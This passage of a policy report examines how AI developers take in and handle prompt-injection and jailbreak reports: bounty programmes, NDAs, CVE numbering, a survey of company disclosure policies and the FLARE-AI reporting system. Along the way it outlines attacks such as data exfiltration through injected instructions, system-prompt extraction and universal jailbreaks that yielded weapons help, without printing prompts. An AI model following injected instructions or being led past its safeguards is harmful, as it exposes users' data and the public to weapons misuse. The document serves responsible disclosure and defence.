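In all these attacks, someone other than the attacker loses something specific, such as private data or control of an account. Microsoft uses this to decide whether a prompt injection is a vulnerability. Its Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems rates an injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or use that person's privileges, without any action by the victim. If the victim has to click on something, the rating drops to "important". An injection that only changes what the model writes is a "content-related issue", which Microsoft assesses under its separate principles for responsible AI.

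The company also needs something it can fix. Microsoft (2025) calls prompt injection an inherent risk of current language models and distinguishes probabilistic from deterministic defences. Probabilistic defences, such as a classifier that looks for hidden instructions, make an attack less likely to succeed, while deterministic defences guarantee that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model does. For example, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could send data out of a Microsoft product through images. Microsoft blocked that route and some similar ones. The model could still follow hidden instructions, but it could no longer leak data that way.

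A company can therefore act on a report about a leak much more easily than on a report about a jailbreak. When a user persuades a model to write something dangerous, the harmful material is the answer, and the company cannot block the route that carries answers to users.

A valid report of prompt injection does not always earn money. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of the assistant, pays up to $30,000 for code injection but no more than $8,000 for manipulating a model's responses. It generally excludes injections that harm only the attacker, as well as categories of flaw for which Microsoft is already investigating broad mitigations. The second exclusion saves Microsoft from paying repeatedly for a known problem, but it gives researchers less reason to look for new examples of a problem that may last for years.

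### Where OpenAI draws the line

OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for risks that may not meet the definition of a security vulnerability. One category covers text from an attacker that hijacks someone else's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The attack must reproduce at least 50% of the time. The CAISI attack, which worked about 50% of the time, would have been borderline.

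OpenAI's public bounty programme excludes jailbreaks, although the company sometimes runs private bounties for particular harms, such as biological ones. The public programme doesn't pay for getting a model to use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm, but it also asks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a condition few jailbreaks can meet. Some vendors have no channel for reporting jailbreaks, so people who find them may have nowhere else to report them.

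The 50% rule makes reports easier to confirm, but it is a poor measure of danger. If an injection works 10% of the time, an attacker who sends it to 1,000 people's agents can expect about 100 victims, and can also keep trying the same person. An attack that fails the rule may therefore be well worth fixing, and a researcher still has good reason to report it.

Borderline cases under the rule are also open to dispute, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of attempts. If an attack succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 81%. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. Researchers near the threshold could report both successes and attempts to help keep OpenAI from rejecting a real flaw after a short run of failures.

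### Flaws that vendors left open

Some other vendors responded far less promptly than OpenAI did to CAISI. In August 2025 Rehberger published a series on his blog, Embrace the Red, about flaws in AI agents, mainly coding agents. Its *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, covering products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and several smaller companies. In *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), he wrote that he had found vulnerabilities in every coding agent he examined and had reported them to the vendors. Many vendors fixed the flaws quickly, some within days. Others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped answering him.

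Rehberger wanted to teach developers and users about these attacks and to put pressure on vendors. The series' website, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), lists as one of its aims drawing attention to unresponsive vendors to encourage "accountability and timely action". The site carries the usual disclaimer about educational purposes, and each post includes notes on how he reported the flaw. In several posts, he explained that he was publishing, after the customary delay, so that users could protect themselves and make informed decisions about the risk.

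Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, reviewed the first half of the series and found an "alarming number" of flaws that vendors had not fixed within 90 or 120 days. He thought that fixing most of them would have made the products much less useful. For example, a coding agent that cannot run commands or visit websites is safer but does less of what its customers bought it for.

If Willison is right, a deadline cannot force a complete repair in these cases, because the vendor would rather accept the criticism than remove the feature. Publication can still help users, who may decide to keep an agent away from passwords or from material written by strangers. But many users of a coding agent will never read a security blog, and attackers also learn which products are still vulnerable.

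Rehberger's decision seems justified where a vendor had been silent for months, since further secrecy would have protected the vendor more than its customers. The case for publishing a working attack is weaker than for publishing a warning, because users can act on a warning alone. But a vendor can more easily dismiss a warning that comes without a demonstration.

In other cases a vendor replies promptly but denies that a vulnerability exists. The researcher John Russell reported four findings about Copilot, including ways to reveal its hidden instructions, get round a limit on file uploads and run commands in its isolated workspace. Microsoft closed the cases in January 2026 because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to the personal blog HackingPassion. Russell said that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same methods. The security company TecnetOne attributes the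 dispute to different definitions. Russell objects to any behaviour that lets users push an AI system past its intended limits, while Microsoft asks whether someone has crossed a security boundary, such as the one between two users' data.

Microsoft's decision was consistent with its published rules, which put the extraction of hidden instructions out of scope. A user who runs commands in an isolated workspace may also harm nobody else. But a flaw that is harmless alone can become serious when combined with another, as CAISI found with ChatGPT Agent. If a vendor says there is no vulnerability and plans no repair, it also loses its best argument for secrecy, which is that the researcher should wait for a repair before publishing.

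### Whether a CVE suits a flaw that may return

EchoLeak got a CVE number even though Microsoft had fixed Copilot on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said in its advisory, as copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), that the number's purpose was "to provide further transparency". At least three of the flaws in Rehberger's series also have CVE numbers, including one in Claude Code and one in GitHub Copilot. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a paper about the series, contrasts vendors that fixed flaws quickly and assigned CVEs with those that acted late or not at all.

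Speakers at a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) described the CVE catalogue as a naming system that identifies flaws but does not rank them. By this standard, a CVE number suits EchoLeak well, because EchoLeak is one way of extracting data from one product. Microsoft closed that route in 2025, though a CVE number does not itself certify that a flaw is gone.

A software flaw report would not suit the underlying weakness, which is the model's inability to separate instructions from other text. That weakness has no single vendor or affected version. David C argues that security teams should treat it as a residual risk and limit what a model can do after reading untrusted material. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model. Gruss thinks that a lasting solution requires redesigning AI agents.

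In October 2025 the CVE Board (2025), which runs the catalogue, discussed a draft guide to when flaws in AI systems, including prompt injections, should get CVE numbers. The group that wrote it emphasised that most problems arise in the applications built on models, not in the models. That favours numbering a leak in Copilot over a model's general tendency to follow hidden instructions.

EchoLeak has also been awkward to classify. INCIBE's Spanish entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists it as command injection, but Microsoft's current record uses a broader category of injection. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses now has an entry for prompt injection. However, according to its guidance, reproduced by CIRCL, indirect injections and jailbreaks may have a different root cause and belong under a different entry.

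The main danger is that people will take "fully mitigated", the phrase in Microsoft's advisory, to mean that Copilot is safe from prompt injection. In August 2026 Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw that let attackers use prompt injection to steal data through a specially made link, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). The security company Varonis had found it. Giving each flaw its own number is useful because customers can see how often the problem returns, which they couldn't see from one permanent entry for "prompt injection in Copilot".

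Automated ratings can instead overstate the risk. In November 2026 a widely used forecasting system still gave EchoLeak about a 7% chance of attack activity within 30 days, higher than for 94% of listed flaws, although Microsoft had closed it more than a year earlier. Records for hosted AI products would be more useful if they showed which route the vendor had blocked, whether the defence was deterministic or probabilistic, and what risk remained. For a probabilistic defence, the vendor could also publish the attack success rate before and after the change, so that customers would know the attack was less reliable but still possible.

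## Bounties under non-disclosure agreements: OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's public bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI and Anthropic both pay selected researchers for universal jailbreaks, an especially dangerous kind in which a single technique works across a wide range of harmful requests. The companies want to know whether one could get their models to help with biological weapons. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal their findings without permission. The companies therefore learn early about flaws that other developers, governments and the public may never hear about.

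### What the companies pay for

In August 2024, Anthropic announced a bounty of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet released. In February 2025, it held a challenge to test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block harmful questions and answers. The challenge drew 339 participants, and four teams shared $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. In May, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in a new round, which began on an unreleased system and later moved to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic now offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026).

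OpenAI opened its first round in July 2025, for ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI, 2025). Participants had to find one prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry in a new conversation. The first to succeed would receive $25,000, and the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000. A second round that September, for GPT-5, offered the same rewards but also required participants to avoid triggering the moderation system (OpenAI, 2025).

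The next round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), opened in April 2026. It covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application, and OpenAI cut the number of questions to five, all on biology. The first person to get all five answers with one prompt would receive $25,000. OpenAI no longer promised a fixed sum for using several prompts, but said it might make smaller awards for partial success.

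In July OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, leaving GPT-5.6 as the model in scope.

OpenAI's April task is easy to understand but a narrow measure of danger. A jailbreak that answers four of the five questions, or needs two prompts, might help an attacker almost as much as one that wins the full reward. Paying only the first winner also gives participants little reason to report a second technique, even though OpenAI would need to block both. Anthropic's offer to pay for each new jailbreak gives them a better incentive to report more than one.

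Both companies have also narrowed the subjects their bounties cover. Anthropic's earlier rounds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its current programme concentrates on biological threats. Someone who finds a jailbreak that helps only with chemical weapons may therefore not qualify for either bounty.

### From application to payment

OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and also invites people from its list of trusted biology testers. Those it accepts must already have a ChatGPT account. They sign the NDA and join a separate platform for the bounty.

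Anthropic explains its process in more detail. Researchers can apply at any time through an online form, and Anthropic invites those it accepts to join through HackerOne. After signing the NDA, they receive the harmful biological questions and free access to a test version of Anthropic's most advanced public model, with the same classifiers that ordinary users face. They may use this access only for authorised red teaming. Because participants have permission to send prompts that might otherwise get them banned, they avoid much of the risk that Longpre and colleagues described.

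Participants can report a jailbreak at any time. Anthropic then grades the model's answers for detail and accuracy under an internal rubric and pays on a sliding scale. It decides at its "sole criteria and discretion" whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information to earn a bounty.

Participants in Anthropic's programme may tell people that it exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not disclose the questions, the other participants' names, details of the safeguards or models, or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has resolved. Anthropic may keep, share or publish whatever they submit, indefinitely and without owing them anything further. Under OpenAI's public terms, which are shorter, the NDA covers all prompts, model answers, findings and communications.

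Researchers who hope to publish a paper should settle what they may write before they sign a non-disclosure agreement. This matters most for those who already have a promising technique, because submitting it could make it hard to publish work they began outside the programme.

### The case for secrecy

The main argument for the NDAs is that a working jailbreak could help someone build a weapon before the developer blocks it. That could do much more harm than an ordinary software flaw. Anthropic expects attackers to look for jailbreaks. It pays outside firms to monitor public forums and black markets for signs of them, and lists this monitoring alongside the bounty among its defences.

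Some of the material remains dangerous after the model is fixed. Any accurate instructions it gave for making a weapon are still useful, and the question set may show which steps experts consider most important. There is a good case for keeping both secret permanently.

The case is weaker for the technique itself. A prompt that one company has blocked may still work elsewhere, perhaps after small changes, so publishing it in full can be risky even after a long delay. But a general account of the weakness, without prompts or answers, would help attackers much less. It would also let other researchers look for the same problem and the public know that the safeguards had failed.

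HackerOne's account of the February 2025 challenge shows that some openness is possible. The public can learn something about the strength of a safeguard from how many people took part and how much they won, without learning how to defeat it.

### What critics object to

The most detailed criticism comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and has reported jailbreaks himself. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. They accept that posting a powerful jailbreak on social media is unsafe, and that researchers should keep it secret while the developer works on a fix, but they argue that the NDAs have no clear end and cover too much.

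Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to restore the custom for disclosing software flaws, in which an embargo lasts a few months and the finder can warn other affected parties privately in the meantime. Under the bounty NDAs, a researcher may have to stay silent about a flaw that no longer exists. They argue that this silence protects the company's reputation more than it protects the public, and keeps policymakers from seeing how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies repair them.

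They also find it unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's published terms seem to forbid this without its consent, since they bar disclosure outside the programme. It is less clear what happens if the researcher independently tests the second company's model and finds that the technique works there too. Anthropic could pass on the warning itself, because its terms allow it to share submissions, but the researcher cannot require it to.

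The other main objection is to how the companies grade jailbreaks. Neither publishes its full criteria, and both have an interest in judging a jailbreak to be minor, because they like to report that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave's organisation has better access to developers than most researchers do, but developers have still disputed the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for repairs. Companies may also disagree widely with each other about how serious a finding is.

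This evidence comes mostly from personal experience, and both writers work in organisations that would benefit from more open testing. But the conflict of interest they describe is plain from the rules, under which the company that pays the reward for a finding, and would be embarrassed by it, also decides whether it counts.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a blunter objection from Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty. She asks why a researcher should accept an NDA for "the privilege" of pointing out an organisation's faults, perhaps without pay. Her point applies well to OpenAI's April round. Everyone who entered had to accept the NDA, whether they won or not, and a researcher with a 5% chance of being first to win the $25,000 would earn $1,250 on average, perhaps for weeks of work.

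It is unclear how many skilled people the NDAs put off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite comments on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, about the GPT-5.5 bounty. Most reactions there were critical, and one potential participant thought the NDA was "a lot to ask". Online complaints don't show how many people would have applied under better terms. The number of people who decline to sign after OpenAI or Anthropic accepts them would be more informative.

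Hiding individual jailbreaks may also offer only limited protection, because attackers could find new ones by combining simple techniques that are already public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks this way in two of four leading models. Secrecy still keeps usable prompts away from people who could only copy them.

### Four immediate remedies

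Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to make four changes now. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade reports.

- **Narrower NDAs.** The agreements would still cover harmful answers and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and could tell governments and other affected developers.
- **Published grading criteria.** An expert in the subject should be able to judge whether a report qualifies as severe. If the company does its own grading, researchers should ideally be able to appeal to an independent expert.
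- **Reporting all year.** Programmes should cover many kinds of harm, including cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and should not open for only a month or two.
- **Regular sharing between developers.** Companies should exchange data on jailbreaks and ways to stop them, and publish how much they use existing arrangements for doing so.

The change to the NDAs is the most important, and it should reduce safety only slightly because it keeps the most dangerous material secret. The time limit prevents a company from blocking publication just by saying its fix is incomplete. The exception for other developers would also protect users whom the current agreements may leave exposed.

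Published criteria are harder to write for biology than for most subjects, because a rubric listing the facts a correct answer must contain could help someone build a weapon. But a company could safely publish how many questions a jailbreak must answer, how reliably it must work, and how much detail earns each level of reward. An outside expert could check the answers in confidence. Under the proposal, senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the company would include such decisions in its published statistics. This would make it harder for a company to hide that it often rejected valid reports.

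OpenAI and Anthropic had already met part of the third demand. Anthropic's programme was continuous by March 2026, and OpenAI's became continuous in July, a few weeks before Barton-Cooper and Gleave published their proposals. Neither company's biological bounty covers as wide a range of harms as Barton-Cooper and Gleave want.

For the fourth, developers could use an existing agreement brokered by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sharing among members would warn several large developers at once, but would not by itself reach a smaller company with the same weakness. Outsiders also cannot tell whether members share promptly, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want figures on the agreement's use.

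### An open channel for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic has already adopted several of these ideas for another subject, cyberattacks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with such attacks, after a reported jailbreak led to the model's temporary withdrawal. The programme does not pay, but anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers.

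| | OpenAI's biological bounty | Anthropic's biological bounty | Anthropic's cyber channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publication of findings | Restricted by the NDA | Only with consent, even after a fix | Yes, once the timing is coordinated |
| Reports to other developers | Unclear | Apparently only with consent | Yes |
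| Severity criteria | Not published in full | Internal rubric | Published draft |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast to outside pressure on Anthropic, which they say opened the cyber channel because it had to show the US government a credible process, not because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous. The timing supports this, but cyber and biological risks also differ. A developer can patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model finds, while no comparable patch exists for a biological weapon. Anthropic also cites the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers.

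This difference justifies stricter rules for biological prompts and answers, but it doesn't explain why a researcher should need permission to warn another developer about a biological jailbreak, where a delay could be more harmful. The biological bounty is an exception to Anthropic's usual approach. For ordinary security flaws in its own systems, the company supports publication after coordination and leaves researchers free to report similar flaws elsewhere.

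Anyone outside that bounty can still report universal jailbreaks on biological threats to Anthropic, through a form linked from its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report such flaws is therefore too strong in Anthropic's case. But Anthropic does not say there whether it will reply, how soon it will act or when the finder may publish, so the form is a poor substitute for the cyber channel.

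### What the UK advises companies to do first

A channel open to everyone brings in more reports, including many that are mistaken or trivial, and somebody has to sort them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, addressed this problem in September 2025 in *From bugs to bypasses*. *From bugs to bypasses* gives advice on bounty and disclosure programmes for ways around AI safeguards. It draws on the NCSC's guidance for software flaws and on AISI's experience of evaluating safeguards and judging a public red-teaming competition.

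They broadly welcomed the programmes from OpenAI and Anthropic. They hoped such programmes would keep safeguards effective after a model's release and encourage responsible disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But they warned that handling the reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme does not automatically make a model safer.

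According to Rowe in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, a developer should have mature processes for managing security and handling disclosures before it opens a programme, or its staff may mishandle the reports they receive. The developer should also review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds. This is especially sensible for a bounty, since the company would otherwise pay outsiders to find problems its own staff could have caught.

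The programme needs a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. OpenAI's test of one prompt and five questions is clearer than Anthropic's promise to pay for "substantial" harmful information. The programme should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique identifier and providing tools for copying and sharing the relevant conversation.

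The NCSC and AISI left several difficult questions for further research. They asked what incentives participants need, how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, and how companies can work together on attacks that affect several models. They also asked how public such programmes should be, which is the main point in dispute over the NDAs.

Other large developers offer less than OpenAI or Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google prefers that people report bad answers through its products, because it says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work by several kinds of specialist. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not explain the technique that produced it, and Google did not acknowledge the report.

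They suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering, because a record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. This is possible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains any particular silence, and OpenAI and Anthropic create such records every time they accept a bounty report. Companies may also fail to answer because they are short of staff.

SpaceXAI asks people to email reports about its models to a safety address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a report of a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A researcher in this position has signed nothing and could legally say more than a bounty participant, but posting the prompt would endanger the public. Publishing the date of the report and a general description of the failure would be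 safer, and would put some pressure on the company without giving attackers the technique.

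## One flaw, many developers: the FLARE-AI reporting system

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on other companies' models. To report it to all of them, a researcher has to work out which companies share the weakness, find a reporting channel for each and fill in a different form every time. Some companies have no channel, and some that have one never reply. In July 2026 a group of researchers released FLARE-AI, a free system for writing one report and sending it to everyone who needs it.

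### Which companies accept reports

In an early case, Nicholas Boucher and colleagues found the same weakness in several companies' commercial language systems and reported it to the companies. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the weakness at the time. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) cite this case in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* as one reason to study how the whole industry handles such reports.

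The three University of Edinburgh researchers took 264 AI companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They searched bounty platforms, the web and a standard file where many websites list security contacts, then checked each company's own site. For 96 companies (36%), they found no way to report a flaw, not even an email address. They collected policies from the other 168 companies, and only 48 (18% of all 264) mentioned AI flaws.

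Nine companies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, invite reports of AI flaws and explain what counts. Another 29 only add AI products or flaws to their usual lists. Eight give a separate address for AI problems, which they do not treat as security flaws, and seven do not accept AI reports. The largest group, 115 companies, accepts vulnerability reports but does not mention AI.

A company may fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has repaired prompt injection flaws that its policy does not explicitly cover. But Piao and colleagues counted a bare email address as a reporting channel, which is of little use if nobody answers, as Barton-Cooper found with xAI (now SpaceXAI). The sample also leaves out most small companies that build products on other companies' models. Preliminary analysis suggests that these companies have not yet adapted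 their policies to AI.

Companies whose policies mention AI accept some kinds of flaw far more readily than others. The table shows how often each kind is in or out of scope.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a company's model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
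| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports of flaws that expose customers' data or the companies' own models, but they mostly reject jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found an acceptance rate of 27% for jailbreaks, based on only 11 mentions. The most common reasons for excluding a problem were that it had no demonstrable effect on security or that the model was behaving as expected. Some companies wrote that they could not reproduce such problems reliably, and a few wrote that they could not patch them.

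Of 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 pay the same as for other flaws, nine pay more and four pay less. But only a minority of companies accept reports about harmful content, which accounts for many public incidents. Piao and colleagues looked at 320 reported incidents involving companies in their sample, and found that discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of them and misinformation another 15%. The incidents came from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, so the database probably misses many technical flaws that companies repaired quietly.

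### Why Google leaves jailbreaks out

Google's bounty for AI flaws pays up to $20,000 for an attack that alters a victim's account or data, but it excludes jailbreaks. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google does not think a reward programme is the right format for problems with a model's content. Piao and colleagues found that Google has also argued in its policies that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be impossible.

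The argument about the user's session is weak, because the people a jailbreak endangers are usually outside the session. Google's argument that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work is stronger, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both may be right, since a company can block one class quickly and still spend years on the general problem. The quick fix is a good reason to accept reports, because the company needs somebody to send it the examples.

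A bounty program must also price each finding and recognise duplicates, which is hard when an attacker can reword a jailbreak endlessly. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google announced plans to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and identify duplicates. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also sensibly exclude harmful answers that people can already find online.

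However, these are reasons not to pay for jailbreaks, and a company can accept reports without paying, as Anthropic does for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Google lets users of its products report an answer as illegal, but on the form it asks why the content is unlawful in their country and warns that submitting a report does not guarantee any action.

### A standard report and a coordination centre

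In March 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) announced a proposal by 34 authors with ties to 24 organisations. The full paper, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, repeats the request for a legal safe harbour that Longpre and others had made a year earlier, and also covers what should happen after a researcher finds a flaw.

The finder would fill in a standard report that any developer could use. It would identify the system, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and name the policy it violates. For a flaw in a model's answers, the authors recommend including a measure of how often the bad answers appear. Developers would replace bare email addresses with a reporting page where finders could stay in touch anonymously while the company worked on a fix. They would accept reports of safety problems as well as security flaws.

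The most ambitious part of the proposal is a new body, the AI Disclosure Coordination Center. It would pass each report to every organisation that might need to act, including data suppliers, developers, model hosting sites, application makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw later. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the embargo and help settle requests to extend it.

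Developers need a common disclosure date because they will not all finish their fixes at once. If a finder publishes as soon as the first company has a fix, the attack still works on the others. If everyone waits for the last company, the slowest one controls the timetable. A coordinator can choose a date that gives most of them a reasonable chance to fix the flaw, and then keep to it. CERT/CC does roughly this for software with its 45-day limit.

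### What is wrong with the existing forms

Several of the same people then built FLARE-AI ("Flaw Reporting for AI"). They compared 12 existing forms and reporting schemes, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and MITRE. They also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and others came from incident databases, bounty platforms and bodies that coordinate disclosure. Some security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found.

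*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) groups the difficulties of reporting a flaw under five headings, starting with finding the right channel. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC. People who found a form often could not tell what would happen after they sent it. Of the 12 schemes, only three accept anonymous reports, nine have some route to publication, and eight share reports with other organisations.

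The schemes also accept different kinds of reports, some only vulnerabilities and others only incidents that have already caused harm. Their categories for flaws and harms do not match, so one organisation cannot easily use another's records.

The forms vary widely in length too. OpenAI's form on the Bugcrowd platform has seven fields and MITRE's has 53. A long form discourages reporters, but a short one may omit what the developer needs. Most forms have a field for the model's name but not for its version or how the reporter used it. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in many versions, and people use it through a website, through their own software and inside other companies' products. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the flaw is already public or soon will be, which developers need to know to decide what to fix first.

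People who find a flaw usually also have to report it to each affected developer themselves. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models probably have the same weakness. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. A volunteer who has already spent weeks on the research may reasonably stop after the first one.

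The fifth problem is that few of the schemes give reporters guidance on material that is illegal to possess, such as images of child sexual abuse.

The comparison covers the questions on the forms and the organisations' promises, but not how well anyone acts on a report. The researchers were also designing a form of their own, so they had an interest in finding faults. But outsiders can check most of the findings by opening the forms, and the Edinburgh study found similar confusion about what companies accept.

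### From one form to several developers

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets chatbots from three companies to help with online fraud. The FLARE-AI form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The researcher answers no, yes and no, so the system treats this as a vulnerability report and hides questions meant for other cases. If criminals had already used the jailbreak to defraud someone, it would be a security incident, and the form would include questions about that too.

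The researcher next selects the three chatbots and can add contact details, without which a developer cannot ask what a step means. The form uses the chatbot selection to find the companies' usage policies and includes a question labelled "potential policy violations". The label was originally "policy violations", which seemed to suggest that the reporter had done something wrong. That matters to people who may have broken a company's terms to find the flaw.

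The researcher then chooses the kind of harm and rates its severity separately for individuals and for society. Academics had asked for two ratings because a problem such as subtle misinformation may do little harm to one person but a great deal across millions of conversations. The researcher describes the jailbreak, explains how to reproduce it, and can add evidence, test results and any plan to publish. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory, but whether a developer can repeat the attack will often depend on the optional ones.

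In the eighth and last step, the researcher downloads the finished report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The system has already selected the three developers and other suitable recipients, such as CERT/CC and incident databases. The researcher can change this selection, and should do so with care if the report contains working prompts.

CERT/CC receives reports through VINCE, the platform it already uses for software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University, experts from CERT/CC and a related AI security team review each report. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also look for the same weakness in products the researcher never tested, so another developer might learn of the jailbreak too. The reviewers can assign CVE numbers and publish notes to warn companies that have built the affected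 models into their own products.

This is more than the researcher could easily do alone. However, CERT/CC may decline the report, because a chatbot that writes a fraudulent message may not have crossed any security boundary. The researcher should also tell CERT/CC which developers already have the report, so that several people don't contact the same company.

### Reports that involve illegal material

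If the researcher answers yes to the question about child sexual abuse material, the system explains which authorities to contact and does not accept the report. This applies to synthetic images as well as real ones. Without the check, a well-meaning reporter might attach an illegal image and the system might pass it to a dozen organisations.

Developers who use FLARE-AI's reports wanted further checks, including one asking reporters to confirm, just before submission, that they had attached nothing illegal. Child safety experts pointed out that people might describe the same problem as "harms to children" or as a human rights issue, so the team put the warning under several categories.

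The experts also recommended letting people send FLARE-AI a separate report with no sensitive material. Some thought it should contain little more than the model's name and a note that there was a problem. Longpre and colleagues instead chose to refer reporters elsewhere. That is safer for reporters and recipients, but the developer of an image generator may learn of a serious fault later than it would from a short notice.

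The opening questions include no similar stop for weapon-making instructions. Possessing them is not usually an offence in itself, but sending them to many recipients would be reckless. Barton-Cooper redacted the evidence in the report to xAI, and anyone who reports a CBRN jailbreak through a shared system should do the same.

### Who receives reports today

FLARE-AI cannot yet deliver reports to everyone its designers want to reach. When they released it on 1 July 2026, they described it as a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. According to Carnegie Mellon, CERT/CC's platform is one of these. For other organisations, the system produces a report and a list of suitable recipients, and the reporter has to send it. This still saves work because the reporter writes everything only once.

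Zhu and colleagues are working with developers, coordinators and databases to finish connecting them to FLARE-AI. Staff from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia, Cohere and Hugging Face advised on the design, so the reports are more likely to suit them, but this does not mean the companies have agreed to act on reports. The team did not consult SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer, although a jailbreak that works on several American models may well work on theirs.

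There is also no evidence yet that FLARE-AI increases the number of useful reports or speeds up repairs. The early trials helped the team find confusing terms and missing options, but did not measure what recipients did with the reports. Easier reporting could even make matters worse for a while. Security researchers warned the team that people could flood the system with near-identical reports, using slightly different prompts for the same jailbreak. They suggested software that recognises similar meanings as well as identical wording. In *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*, the Argentine news site El Destape also reports specialists' concerns about filtering out irrelevant reports and finding bodies with the authority to confirm the rest.

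Small developers may find the system harder to use than large ones. A big company can connect the reports to software that sorts and sends them to the right teams. A start-up may have one engineer reading an inbox, and would gain more from a coordinator that checked the reports first.

### A clearinghouse that would also grade and pay

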